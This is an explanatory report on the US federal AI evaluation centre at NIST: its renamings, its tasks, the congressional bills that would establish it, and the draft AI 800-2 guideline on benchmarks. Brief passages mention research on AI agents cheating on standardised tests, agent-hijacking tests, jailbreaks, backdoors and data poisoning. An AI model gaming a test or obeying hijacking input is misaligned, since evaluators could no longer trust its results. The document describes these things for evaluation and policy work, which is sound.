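# Federal AI evaluation at NIST and the Department of Energy: what a standards centre would do

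## What are NIST, the Department of Energy laboratories and the federal AI centre?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and since 2023 it has housed a small centre that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems and helps write technical guidance about them. The centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Department of Energy, a far larger organisation, owns the national laboratories, which have supercomputers, nuclear scientists and buildings where people may handle classified information.

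### The measuring agency and the laboratories

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American industry had, in NIST's words, "a second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. Two factories can make parts that fit together only if they measure length the same way. NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its work now includes atomic clocks, computer chips, the electricity grid and electronic health records.

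*NIST*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency that does not enforce mandatory standards. It can publish a method for measuring how easily an attacker can trick a chatbot, but it cannot fine a company that ignores the method or keep the chatbot off the market. Such powers belong to sector regulators, which have legal authority over one industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medicines.

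The Department of Energy has a role in AI testing because it inherited the laboratories that built the first atomic bombs. Its National Nuclear Security Administration still looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and has recently launched its first department-wide cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model would really help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know the right answer, which is classified, and so needs a security clearance.

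The Department of Energy's other asset is computing power. On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science (the text is on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page). He directed the department to identify federal computers that could serve the programme, including the supercomputers at the national laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Genesis is for research rather than testing, but large AI tests also need powerful computers.

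### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or how it can fail. The Associated Press compares evaluations to crash tests in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The federal road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. NIST and its centre can test AI systems, but they cannot impose requirements based on the results. There is also no agreed equivalent of the crash test for AI, because a general-purpose model does thousands of different jobs, and good results on one are weak evidence of how it will do on another.

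A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like a school exam with an answer key, and it lets people compare systems. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but a system can score well for the wrong reason, as a student can on an exam. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) reported research on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) try to cheat on standardised tests.

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would establish the centre in law, briefly defines it as "structured adversarial testing efforts". A House bill from Rep. Lieu's office adds a controlled environment and a simulation of real-world conditions. Almost any organised attack would meet the Senate definition, but an afternoon of people typing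 offensive messages into a chatbot probably wouldn't meet the House one.

Blue-teaming is an independent review of a system's defences in which the reviewers also provide ways to fix the weaknesses they find. Here the shopkeeper hires a locksmith, who lists the weak doors and offers better locks. In computer security, a blue team is more often the side that defends during an exercise, but the Senate bill's definition covers the outside reviewer.

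A testbed is a physical or virtual facility equipped for rigorous, repeatable tests. A wind tunnel is a testbed for aircraft, and a simulated office can be one for software. NIST reports that the centre built a replica of Google's workplace programs, filled with thousands of realistic machine-generated files, to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents.

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical standard that an open standards body agrees on and that nobody must follow unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. One example is the National Electrical Code, which covers the wiring in American houses. A private association writes the code through committees of manufacturers, electricians and inspectors, and it binds electricians only where a state or city has adopted it as law, as most have. Nearly everything NIST writes about AI also starts out with no law requiring anyone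 to follow it.

### Three names in three years

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The order directed NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to make test environments available. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute the same year, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026).

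In spring 2024 NIST started a public challenge on generative AI and a programme called ARIA, which tests how AI affects people and society in real use. On 26 July it released draft guidance on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could also help someone make a weapon or mount a cyberattack. The same day it released Dioptra, free software that measures how much a given type of attack degrades a system.

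Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office. The GAO, Congress's audit office, dates his first rescissions to 20 January 2025. His administration kept the institute, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards".

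The work changed less than that language of a clean break suggested. Cybersecurity and biosecurity, which had been among the 2023 tasks, stayed at the top of Lutnick's list. ARIA also continued in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the centre. The clearest additions were assessments of foreign AI systems and a brief to resist foreign regulation, neither of which matches any of the three testing tasks from Biden's order.

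*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the centre's third name to July 2025, when President Trump said he could not stand the word "artificial". He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his followers on alternatives in September 2026, and announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations three days later. On 29 September he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order under which the executive branch replaces "AI" with "SI" as far as the law permits. By 12 October, Reuters was using the centre's new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

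Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "superintelligence" with the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. This includes spam filters, whereas elsewhere the word means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Because the definition is the same, the new name did not change the scope of the centre's work. The change applies only to non-statutory documents, so laws keep the old term, and the Senate bill would create a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation". Usage is inconsistent in the meantime. Giella found a Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" for science in which half of the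 12 listed projects still had "AI" in their descriptions.

### What the centre does now

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's six current tasks. The list is Lutnick's from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable change is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to the Information Technology Laboratory. The centre has a budget of about $10 million a year and an acting director.

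The centre works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Most of its practical access comes from voluntary agreements with AI developers and outside evaluators. According to NIST's slides, the centre has memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These give it privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff may try to get around a model's safeguards. The centre reports its results to the developer in confidence. Research agreements with groups such as RAND, a policy institute, and METR, which measures AI capabilities, provide private benchmarks and data. More than 290 other organisations take part through NIST's AI Consortium.

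A company can decline to sign these agreements. That is probably an advantage, because a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish the company than to one that can. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has since made the arrangement more complicated for the most capable models.

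Under these agreements the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. For classified work it has to coordinate with others, which is a separate task on the list. It chairs a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members include the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the former Department of Defense), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce is meant to let the centre draw on expertise that a small office in a measurement agency will never have itself, and pass findings to the agencies that can use them.

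The centre also compares the capabilities of American and "adversary" models and tracks how widely people adopt foreign ones. It looks for security flaws and malign influence in adversary systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

The sixth task is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work with NIST staff for US "dominance" of international standards. This fits poorly with the other tasks, because the centre's measurements are useful to outsiders only so far as they believe it would report the same results whoever they favoured. A foreign government that reads the full list of tasks has some reason to discount an unflattering assessment of a rival's model. The remedy is to publish methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

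### The AI Action Plan and its audit

The White House issued a second set of instructions, America's AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. It makes more than a hundred recommendations for federal agencies and has a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem". According to the plan's text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), rigorous evaluations can help to define and measure reliability in regulated industries, and regulators should over time explore using them when they apply existing law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a separate section on national security argues that the risks in today's American frontier models are a preview of what adversaries will have later. CSET also cautioned that the plan's key measures are only proposals, limited to the tools the federal government and its agencies already have.

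For each main evaluation task, the table shows what NIST reported in March 2026 and what the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found in its audit of the plan that August.

| Task in the plan | Who | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations | NIST, with the centre | Draft practices for automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2 (NIST) |
| The science of measuring AI models | NIST, Energy, National Science Foundation | A paper on statistical models for evaluations; an automated red-teaming system (NIST) |
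| Meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers | The centre | A public webinar series, with over 1,700 registrants in March (NIST) |
| Testbeds in secure, real-world settings | Energy, National Science Foundation | Science Foundation testbeds for agriculture, transport, disaster response and other fields (Wilson Center) |
| A consortium on new measurement science | Commerce | A "re-envisioned" consortium, still on the list of future work (NIST) |
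| Evaluations of frontier models for security risks | The centre | Assessments of three Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK (Wilson Center) |

Some of these matches are loose. The White House wanted guidelines that would help an agency such as the Department of Agriculture test a system for its own purposes, whereas NIST's stated goal for the work that includes AI 800-2 is guidelines "for frontier developers". The webinars come from the Information Technology Laboratory, not the centre, and an online lecture with 1,700 people signed up differs from a working meeting where evaluators compare notes. The Wilson Center credits the National Science Foundation with work on testbeds but reports none from the Department of Energy, which shared the assignment.

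The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the whole plan. As of 27 August 2026, it judged 7 complete, 54 partly carried out and 9 in progress, and it could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Those 33 are not necessarily failures, since some of the work may be secret. But "complete" is generous, because it means only that an agency had produced a public administrative output. The Wilson Center observes that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

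Model evaluation is one of the areas where the Wilson Center's audit found more progress. Three assessments by the federal AI centre covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, in a preliminary version with Britain's AI Security Institute, the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3. The Wilson Center took the existence of several publications as evidence of "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report". It found no public record of how agencies use the results, whether in purchasing, protecting infrastructure or other work. It attributes this to confusion within the AI industry about what benchmarks are good for. That may be right, though agencies could also be using the findings without announcing it. In August, the month of the audit's cut-off, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports public, according to ABC News.

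## What would Congress have the centre do?

No law establishes the centre, so a future Commerce Secretary could close it or change its work without asking Congress. Several bills would put a voluntary testing centre into law. S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, has the longest list of tasks. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced it on 26 February 2026 with one more senator from each party. Section 101 would give the head of NIST 90 days to establish the centre.

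### The mission and the seventeen functions

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the proposed centre would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". The bill does not define "robust", but its definition of a testbed requires "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". An assessment may therefore count as robust if another team can follow the same steps and reach the same answer. Finished practices could then go to standards development organisations, which agree voluntary consensus standards.

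A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes might use the centre's evaluation practices to decide how many summaries to check, who should check them and what counts as a serious error. The centre would have no say in whether the hospital bought the software.

Seventeen functions follow the mission, lettered A to Q in no order of priority. The first takes up half a sentence and would have the centre assess AI systems "using publicly available or voluntarily provided information". That clause would cover most of the work the centre is now known for, including its tests of unreleased models under agreements with developers and its assessments of Chinese models.

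Two more functions deal with dangerous uses, but in weaker terms. The centre would examine "safeguards and best practices" against cyber attacks on AI systems and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That falls short of switching off a model's safeguards and measuring how much it knows about nerve agents. Such tests fit better in the separate testbed programme with the Department of Energy, under section 102.

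Guidance makes up the largest part of the list. The centre would write security guidance for operators of the computers used to train models. This would cover data poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The centre would also write guidelines on detecting machine-made images, video and text, and on watermarking, which embeds a mark of origin in the content. It would develop a toolkit with the Department of Homeland Security for organisations dealing with a cyber incident that involves AI. It would also work on minimum quality standards for the biological, chemical and other scientific data that developers use in training.

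On security testing, the centre would support red-teaming, which it could do by advising outside testers. But it would have to establish blue-teaming capabilities, so it would need access to skilled reviewers.

The centre's work on metrics may be its most useful. It would catalogue the measures and methods that industry and academia use, test whether they work, and document tools that assess reliability, accuracy and robustness. A benchmark that every developer quotes may mostly measure whether a model has seen the answers before. Developers with high scores have little reason to check for this, unlike a measurement agency. Function Q, on identifying "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", seems to describe much the same work in vaguer terms.

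The centre would produce resources that other federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations. It would also hold meetings twice a year with agencies and companies, and examine how the government could use AI against fraud. It would coordinate with allies on building testbeds and with similar institutes abroad on standards research.

Two functions fit under none of these headings. The centre would work with the Secretary of Labor to compile a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, and it would study weak points in the supply chain for computer chips. NIST already works on chips, but the list of occupations looks like a job for another office.

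### Advisers, standards and foreign control

Section 101 would also give the centre a standing group of outside advisers. Within 180 days NIST would have to form a consortium of researchers, federal laboratories, civil-society groups and companies of all sizes, including firms that only use AI. NIST's director would consult the consortium at least quarterly and report to Congress once a year on its members' contributions, but would not have to follow its advice. NIST already has its AI Consortium, so the clause would mostly protect an existing arrangement and put it on a fixed schedule.

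NIST would also support voluntary consensus standards for testing the components of AI systems. The bill lists six subjects:

- the physical infrastructure for training models, including cloud computing
- the physical infrastructure for running them
- the data for training
- the data for evaluating a trained model
- trained or partly trained models, and software built on them
- human-in-the-loop testing, in which a person takes part while the system works

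The list runs from the data centre to the user, which makes sense because faults can enter at any stage. A chatbot may pass every test of the model alone and still leak customers' records because someone set up the cloud servers badly. Tests that involve people can catch other faults, such as a doctor trusting a diagnostic program so much that she stops checking it. The director may leave out any of the six items.

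Companies under the "ownership, control, or influence" of the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could not use any of the centre's resources. A company meets this definition if one of those governments could direct its affairs in a way that might expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. Power that the government has never used still counts, whether it comes from shares, a contract or the ability to influence who sits on the board. This definition suits a defence contractor better than an AI start-up, which may have no classified contract to harm.

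The bar would keep a Chinese state-controlled developer out of the consortium and the testbeds. The centre could still assess that developer's models, because function A allows assessment from public information. The bill does not define "resources", but the word can hardly be meant to cover guidelines that the centre publishes online.

### Who could see a company's data

When a developer shares an unreleased model or the details of its safeguards with the centre, Section 101 lets the developer decide which of that content is confidential. Only the developer and the centre may have access to the confidential content, and it is exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. NIST's director may release information that staff have combined and stripped of names.

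The argument for such strict rules is that a company would stop sharing its test results if it thought a competitor could get them with a records request. But the bill has no procedure for challenging a company that marks everything confidential. Combined data also gives less anonymity than it seems to, because so few companies build frontier models that an insider could often guess which one a figure came from.

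As written, the bill's limit on access has no exception for other agencies, so the centre could not pass a company's confidential material to the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy, although both sit on its TRAINS taskforce. A company could perhaps get round this by giving the material to each agency itself. The bill also leaves unclear whether a test result counts as the company's content if the centre's staff produced it with the help of confidential material. This matters because outsiders most want to read such results.

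### What happens if a company refuses

Nothing in section 101 gives NIST's director "any enforcement authority that was not in effect" the day before the bill's enactment. Because NIST is a non-regulatory agency, the centre would have practically no way to compel an AI developer to do anything.

If a developer built a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and declined to let the centre test it before release, the centre could not demand a copy, ask a court for the company's own test results or delay the launch. Once the model was on sale, staff could subscribe like any other customer, but the terms of service would forbid them to attack the model's safeguards. The present voluntary agreements waive those terms. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its refusal would matter much less, because the centre could download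 them and test the model in private.

Suppose the developer agrees to the test, the centre finds a serious weakness, and the developer releases the model anyway. The centre could explain the problem again, offer repairs and write general guidance about similar weaknesses. It could perhaps publish its finding, subject to the confidentiality rules. It could not fine the developer, order a repair or recall the product. A sector regulator might act, but the centre could not share the developer's confidential material, so the regulator would probably have to find the weakness itself.

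The clause limits only the powers that section 101 gives to NIST's director, so it takes no powers away from other agencies and does not prevent a later law from making the centre's practices compulsory.

### How the bills differ

S. 3952 is the second attempt at this bill. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" with a nearly identically worded mission. The consortium, the six subjects, the confidentiality rules and the enforcement clause are also much the same. The 2026 bill keeps all seven functions from the 2024 committee version and adds ten. Some of the additions, including the resources for agencies and the meetings twice a year, closely follow the White House's AI Action Plan. The Office of Senator Young (2026) says the new version reflects that plan and the Commerce Department's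 "pro-innovation rebrand" of the centre.

The bill lost most of its focus on safety before the change of president. As first introduced in April 2024, it had the institute develop guidelines for "safe" development and use of AI. Cantwell's own committee changed this to "reliable and secure" in the version it reported that December, and the 2026 bill has only "secure". The committee also removed guidelines on privacy and other rights, and work on tracking incidents in which AI had caused harm. By the end of 2024, the word "safety" appeared in section 101 only in the institute's name, and the 2026 bill removed it from the name too.

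In 2024, committee members also cut the definition of red-teaming, which had listed what testers should look for, such as harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Nearly the same list appears in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a large U.S. House package from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with text dated 21 April. The bill's centre would advance the science of measuring "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety", and help the public and local governments understand these issues. Staff, consortium members and outsiders could report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously, which neither Senate bill provides for.

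Lieu's bill defines an AI system less well, because it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". Word processors now come with AI assistants that can read files and send messages, and the centre built its replica of Google's workplace programs to test attacks on such assistants. Taken literally, the exclusion could make it unclear whether the bill covers this testing, which is some of the centre's better work.

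The House Science Committee chose a third approach in the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which it took up in June, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The centre's main activity would be to measure risks to national and economic security, so model evaluation, which gets half a sentence in the Senate, is central to this bill. The director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, under which the centre could run both classified and unclassified tests. The bill also lists attacks to defend against, including jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers.

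Most of these duties apply to "covered" AI systems, which the centre would have 180 days to define based on their national or economic security implications. This flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but members of Congress would be voting on a scope they had not seen. The earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, would have the centre help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and then, after consulting AI developers, publish them. The committee's text keeps the support for the laboratories but leaves out the duty to publish.

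The House Science Committee text would require the centre to assess whether developers and evaluators are adopting its voluntary standards, and what stops them. S. 3952 has no equivalent requirement. Without such an assessment, Congress could fund voluntary guidance for years without learning whether anyone used it.

The bills also protect companies in different ways. The Senate bill restricts who may see confidential material. Under the House committee's text, other agencies could see what a company shares, but the public could not without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Lieu's bill has a similar ban on regulatory use and makes all data sharing voluntary, but it adds no new exemption from freedom-of-information requests. A ban on regulatory use encourages candour, but if a bank's AI supplier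 told the centre about a flaw, the banking regulator could know of the flaw and still be unable to use that information against the supplier.

| | Senate, 2024 | Senate, 2026 | House committee, 2026 | Lieu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Voluntary practices for assessment | The same | Measuring security risks | Measurement science, including safety |
| Red-teaming | Brief definition | Brief definition | No definition | Full definition |
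| Access to confidential data | Company and institute | Company and centre | Other agencies too; public only with consent | No special rule |
| Regulatory use of shared data | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | Banned | Banned |
| Money for the centre | No sum in section 101 | No sum in section 101 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $10 million for 2027 |
| Expiry | None | None | After five years | After six years |

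None of these bills would require the centre to publish its assessments of models. The House committee's text allows the director to publish them "as the Director determines appropriate", and the others leave open whether to publish them. Even if one of these bills had been law in August 2026, when Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, the centre would not have had to publish its assessments.

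### Supporters and critics

The Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collects endorsements for the launch of S. 3952. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that NIST is uniquely placed to write guidance and benchmarks but has a tenth of the staff and funding of Britain's AI Security Institute. SeedAI, a non-profit, made a broader case for a permanent centre: "the foundation of American AI leadership is institutional, not just industrial". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill for bringing people together around "AI safety best practices", although section 101 no longer contains the word "safety". He also wanted Congress to follow it with legislation on AI's full impact on workers and families.

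There seems to be little opposition to a voluntary centre itself, although a sponsor's collection of endorsements is bound to be favourable. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, after adding work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Foushee withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments.

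Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all ten AI bills before the committee that day, but her office complained that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and kept others from coming up, including efforts on young people's exposure to AI.

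Other critics think a voluntary centre is too small an answer. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine a law for the centre with limits on state AI laws. A safety group objected that the package as a whole does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said she was "especially proud" of the bill on the centre, in InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*. In October Cantwell released a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She is a lead sponsor of S. 3952, so she presumably considers a voluntary centre necessary but not enough.

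### Where the bills stand

The 2024 bill got through the Senate Commerce Committee, and its sponsors hoped to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. It was left out after a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, where S. 3952 has been since February. BillTrack50, a website that follows legislation, recorded only a corrected reprint in March, and in late August Modern Action, a similar site, found no vote scheduled. Cruz may see the new version differently because of the centre's new name and the links to Trump's plan, but his objections to the 2024 bill are an obvious obstacle.

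H.R. 9363 has moved faster. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June, and the committee voted a week later. It had five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*. As of early August, Modern Action listed no action after the committee vote. Lieu's package was not among the ten bills the committee approved in June, although several of those bills resemble parts of it, including the one for a national AI research resource.

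The defence bill is again the most likely way into law for a measure that has wide support but no floor time. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including some on water projects and forests. None of their titles mentions AI, but a centre at NIST could easily go in the ninth, "Other Matters", so the titles do not show whether the centre is in the bill. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

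## How does the centre write voluntary assessment practices?

The bills would have the centre develop voluntary practices for assessing AI systems, which it already does. The clearest example is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft guideline on tests that a computer can run and mark without a person reading every answer. The draft is about halfway through a process that in theory starts with a measurement problem, goes through public comment and ends with a standard that companies and governments agree on.

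### From a measurement problem to a draft

AI 800-2 addresses people's tendency to read too much into benchmark scores. In an example from NIST's list of open questions about AI measurement, a developer claims that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark only measured how often it answered maths problems correctly. A model can get a problem right because it has seen a very similar one before. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people take it to measure. The list also covers results that people generalise without good reason, for instance from exam questions to work in a hospital.

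For the draft guideline, the centre's staff drew on tests of frontier models they had run with American developers and on research at NIST and elsewhere. In December 2025 they hosted foreign institutes and companies in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss automated tests. NIST says the preliminary consensus from those talks reflects much of the centre's own work, including the draft guideline. The centre released the draft on 30 January 2026.

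NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is written mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop AI systems, use them or test them for others. The centre also wants to help people who only read the results, such as a purchasing officer comparing two products. It recommends automated benchmarks mainly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, and accepts that these benchmarks cannot answer every question about a system.

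### Public comment and the wait for a final version

Anyone could comment on AI 800-2 by email for 60 days, until 31 March 2026. The centre asked which practices were missing, which were already established and when another kind of test would work better. It did not plan to publish the replies, so outsiders can see only the comments that their writers chose to post, and it is hard to tell who influenced the text.

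The posted comments come from different kinds of groups. Civil rights organisations signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which praises the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asks the centre to expand it. Researchers argue in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an AI agent has to be reliable as well as accurate. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and certifiers increasingly use evaluation results, and asks for guidance that takes these non-technical readers into account.

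By early December, eight months after comments closed, NIST's list of the centre's news showed no final AI 800-2. The older AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful general-purpose models, has been in draft much longer. The centre published a first draft in July 2024 and a second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and universities, says the centre adopted many of its suggestions between the two drafts, so comments can change a text. But the second consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no final version. The second draft came out five days before the change of president, which may partly explain the delay.

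NIST can finish AI guidance, though a final document in this field may last only a year or two before it is revised. Its cybersecurity staff published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in January 2024 and, according to NIST, a final edition in 2025. They reopened it on 9 November 2026 with a new draft focused on attacks on AI agents, and are taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

| Document | Subject | First public version | Comments closed | Latest status |
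|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | July 2024 | March 2025 (second draft) | No final version listed |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | January 2026 | March 2026 | No final version listed |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | February 2026 | No draft stage | Published report |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring systems in use | March 2026 | No draft stage | Published report |
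| SP 2400-801 | How much AI helps its users | November 2026 | Open until February 2027 | Draft |

AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 are research reports, which probably explains why they came out faster. AI 800-4 describes the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. The number of the newest draft, SP 2400-801, suggests that NIST is moving its AI documents to a new series, since the taxonomy of attacks used to be AI 100-2 and is now SP 2400-102. By that pattern, SP 2400-801 would replace AI 800-1, the misuse guideline, but SP 2400-801 covers a narrower subject, and it is unclear whether the centre still intends to finish AI 800-1.

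### The handover to a standards body

A NIST guideline becomes a voluntary consensus standard only if a standards body adopts it. For AI testing, the main bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together. Companies, universities and agencies send experts through their national member, which for the United States is the American National Standards Institute. The experts revise the text in committee, and then the countries vote on it. NIST can propose a text and argue for it but cannot decide the outcome.

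To speed this up, NIST started a pilot programme of "zero drafts". NIST's staff write a full text with public input and give it to a standards body, so that the committee has a draft to work from. One of the first two covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and the other covers documenting models and datasets. NIST wants the testing draft to be a general framework that fits with existing and future ISO and IEC standards.

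NIST released the outline for the testing draft in July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September. On 27 March 2026, more than eight months after releasing the outline, NIST still described the full text as a "next step", along with submission to a standards body. The international committee work comes after the first draft. None of the centre's assessment guidelines seems to have become a consensus standard yet.

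In the outline, NIST has organisations start with their objectives, derive requirements from them and then choose methods. It also warns that some properties can be tested in theory but not in practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports voluntary standards because they are flexible, and asked NIST to prioritise adversarial testing. NIST says it has set up a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation.

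These efforts overlap. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, on fitting tests to particular applications, and took comments until 6 October. A small company planning one evaluation may not know which of the three documents to read first.

Evaluators abroad may already be using AI 800-2, although it is still a draft that the centre could change. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, completed its first guidance document in July. The network's members come from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for details of how to test AI agents.

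### What an evaluator has to do

The draft of AI 800-2 has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A state agency might, for example, have to choose between two AI models to repair faults in the software that pays unemployment benefits.

The agency should first write down what it wants to know. A test can show which model repairs more of the faults that the agency's staff report, but the question of which model is the better programmer is much too broad. Finding out whether someone could use a model to break into the agency's system needs a different test.

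Next it chooses the tasks. Using 200 faults from the agency's own records, each with an automatic check that shows whether a repair works, would be better than using a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults from open-source software. The benchmark would save a lot of work, but the agency's code may be 40 years old and in a language the benchmark does not cover.

The agency then fixes the test settings: the exact instructions, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and the point at which a run stops. It also has to fix the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. If model A can run its repairs and correct them while model B has to get them right the first time, a difference in their scores is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

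The right settings depend on the objective. The agency cares about ordinary performance, so it should test the models the way its staff would use them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should give it good tools and many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same and a low score with poor tools or few attempts would not rule out the risk.

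Finally, the agency reports the scores with their uncertainty and limits its claims to what it tested. It could report that model A repaired 70% of 200 past faults in the benefits software with a given set of tools, but not that the model can do 70% of a programmer's job, because programmers also talk to users, design new features and decide which faults matter.

### Two models and 200 tasks

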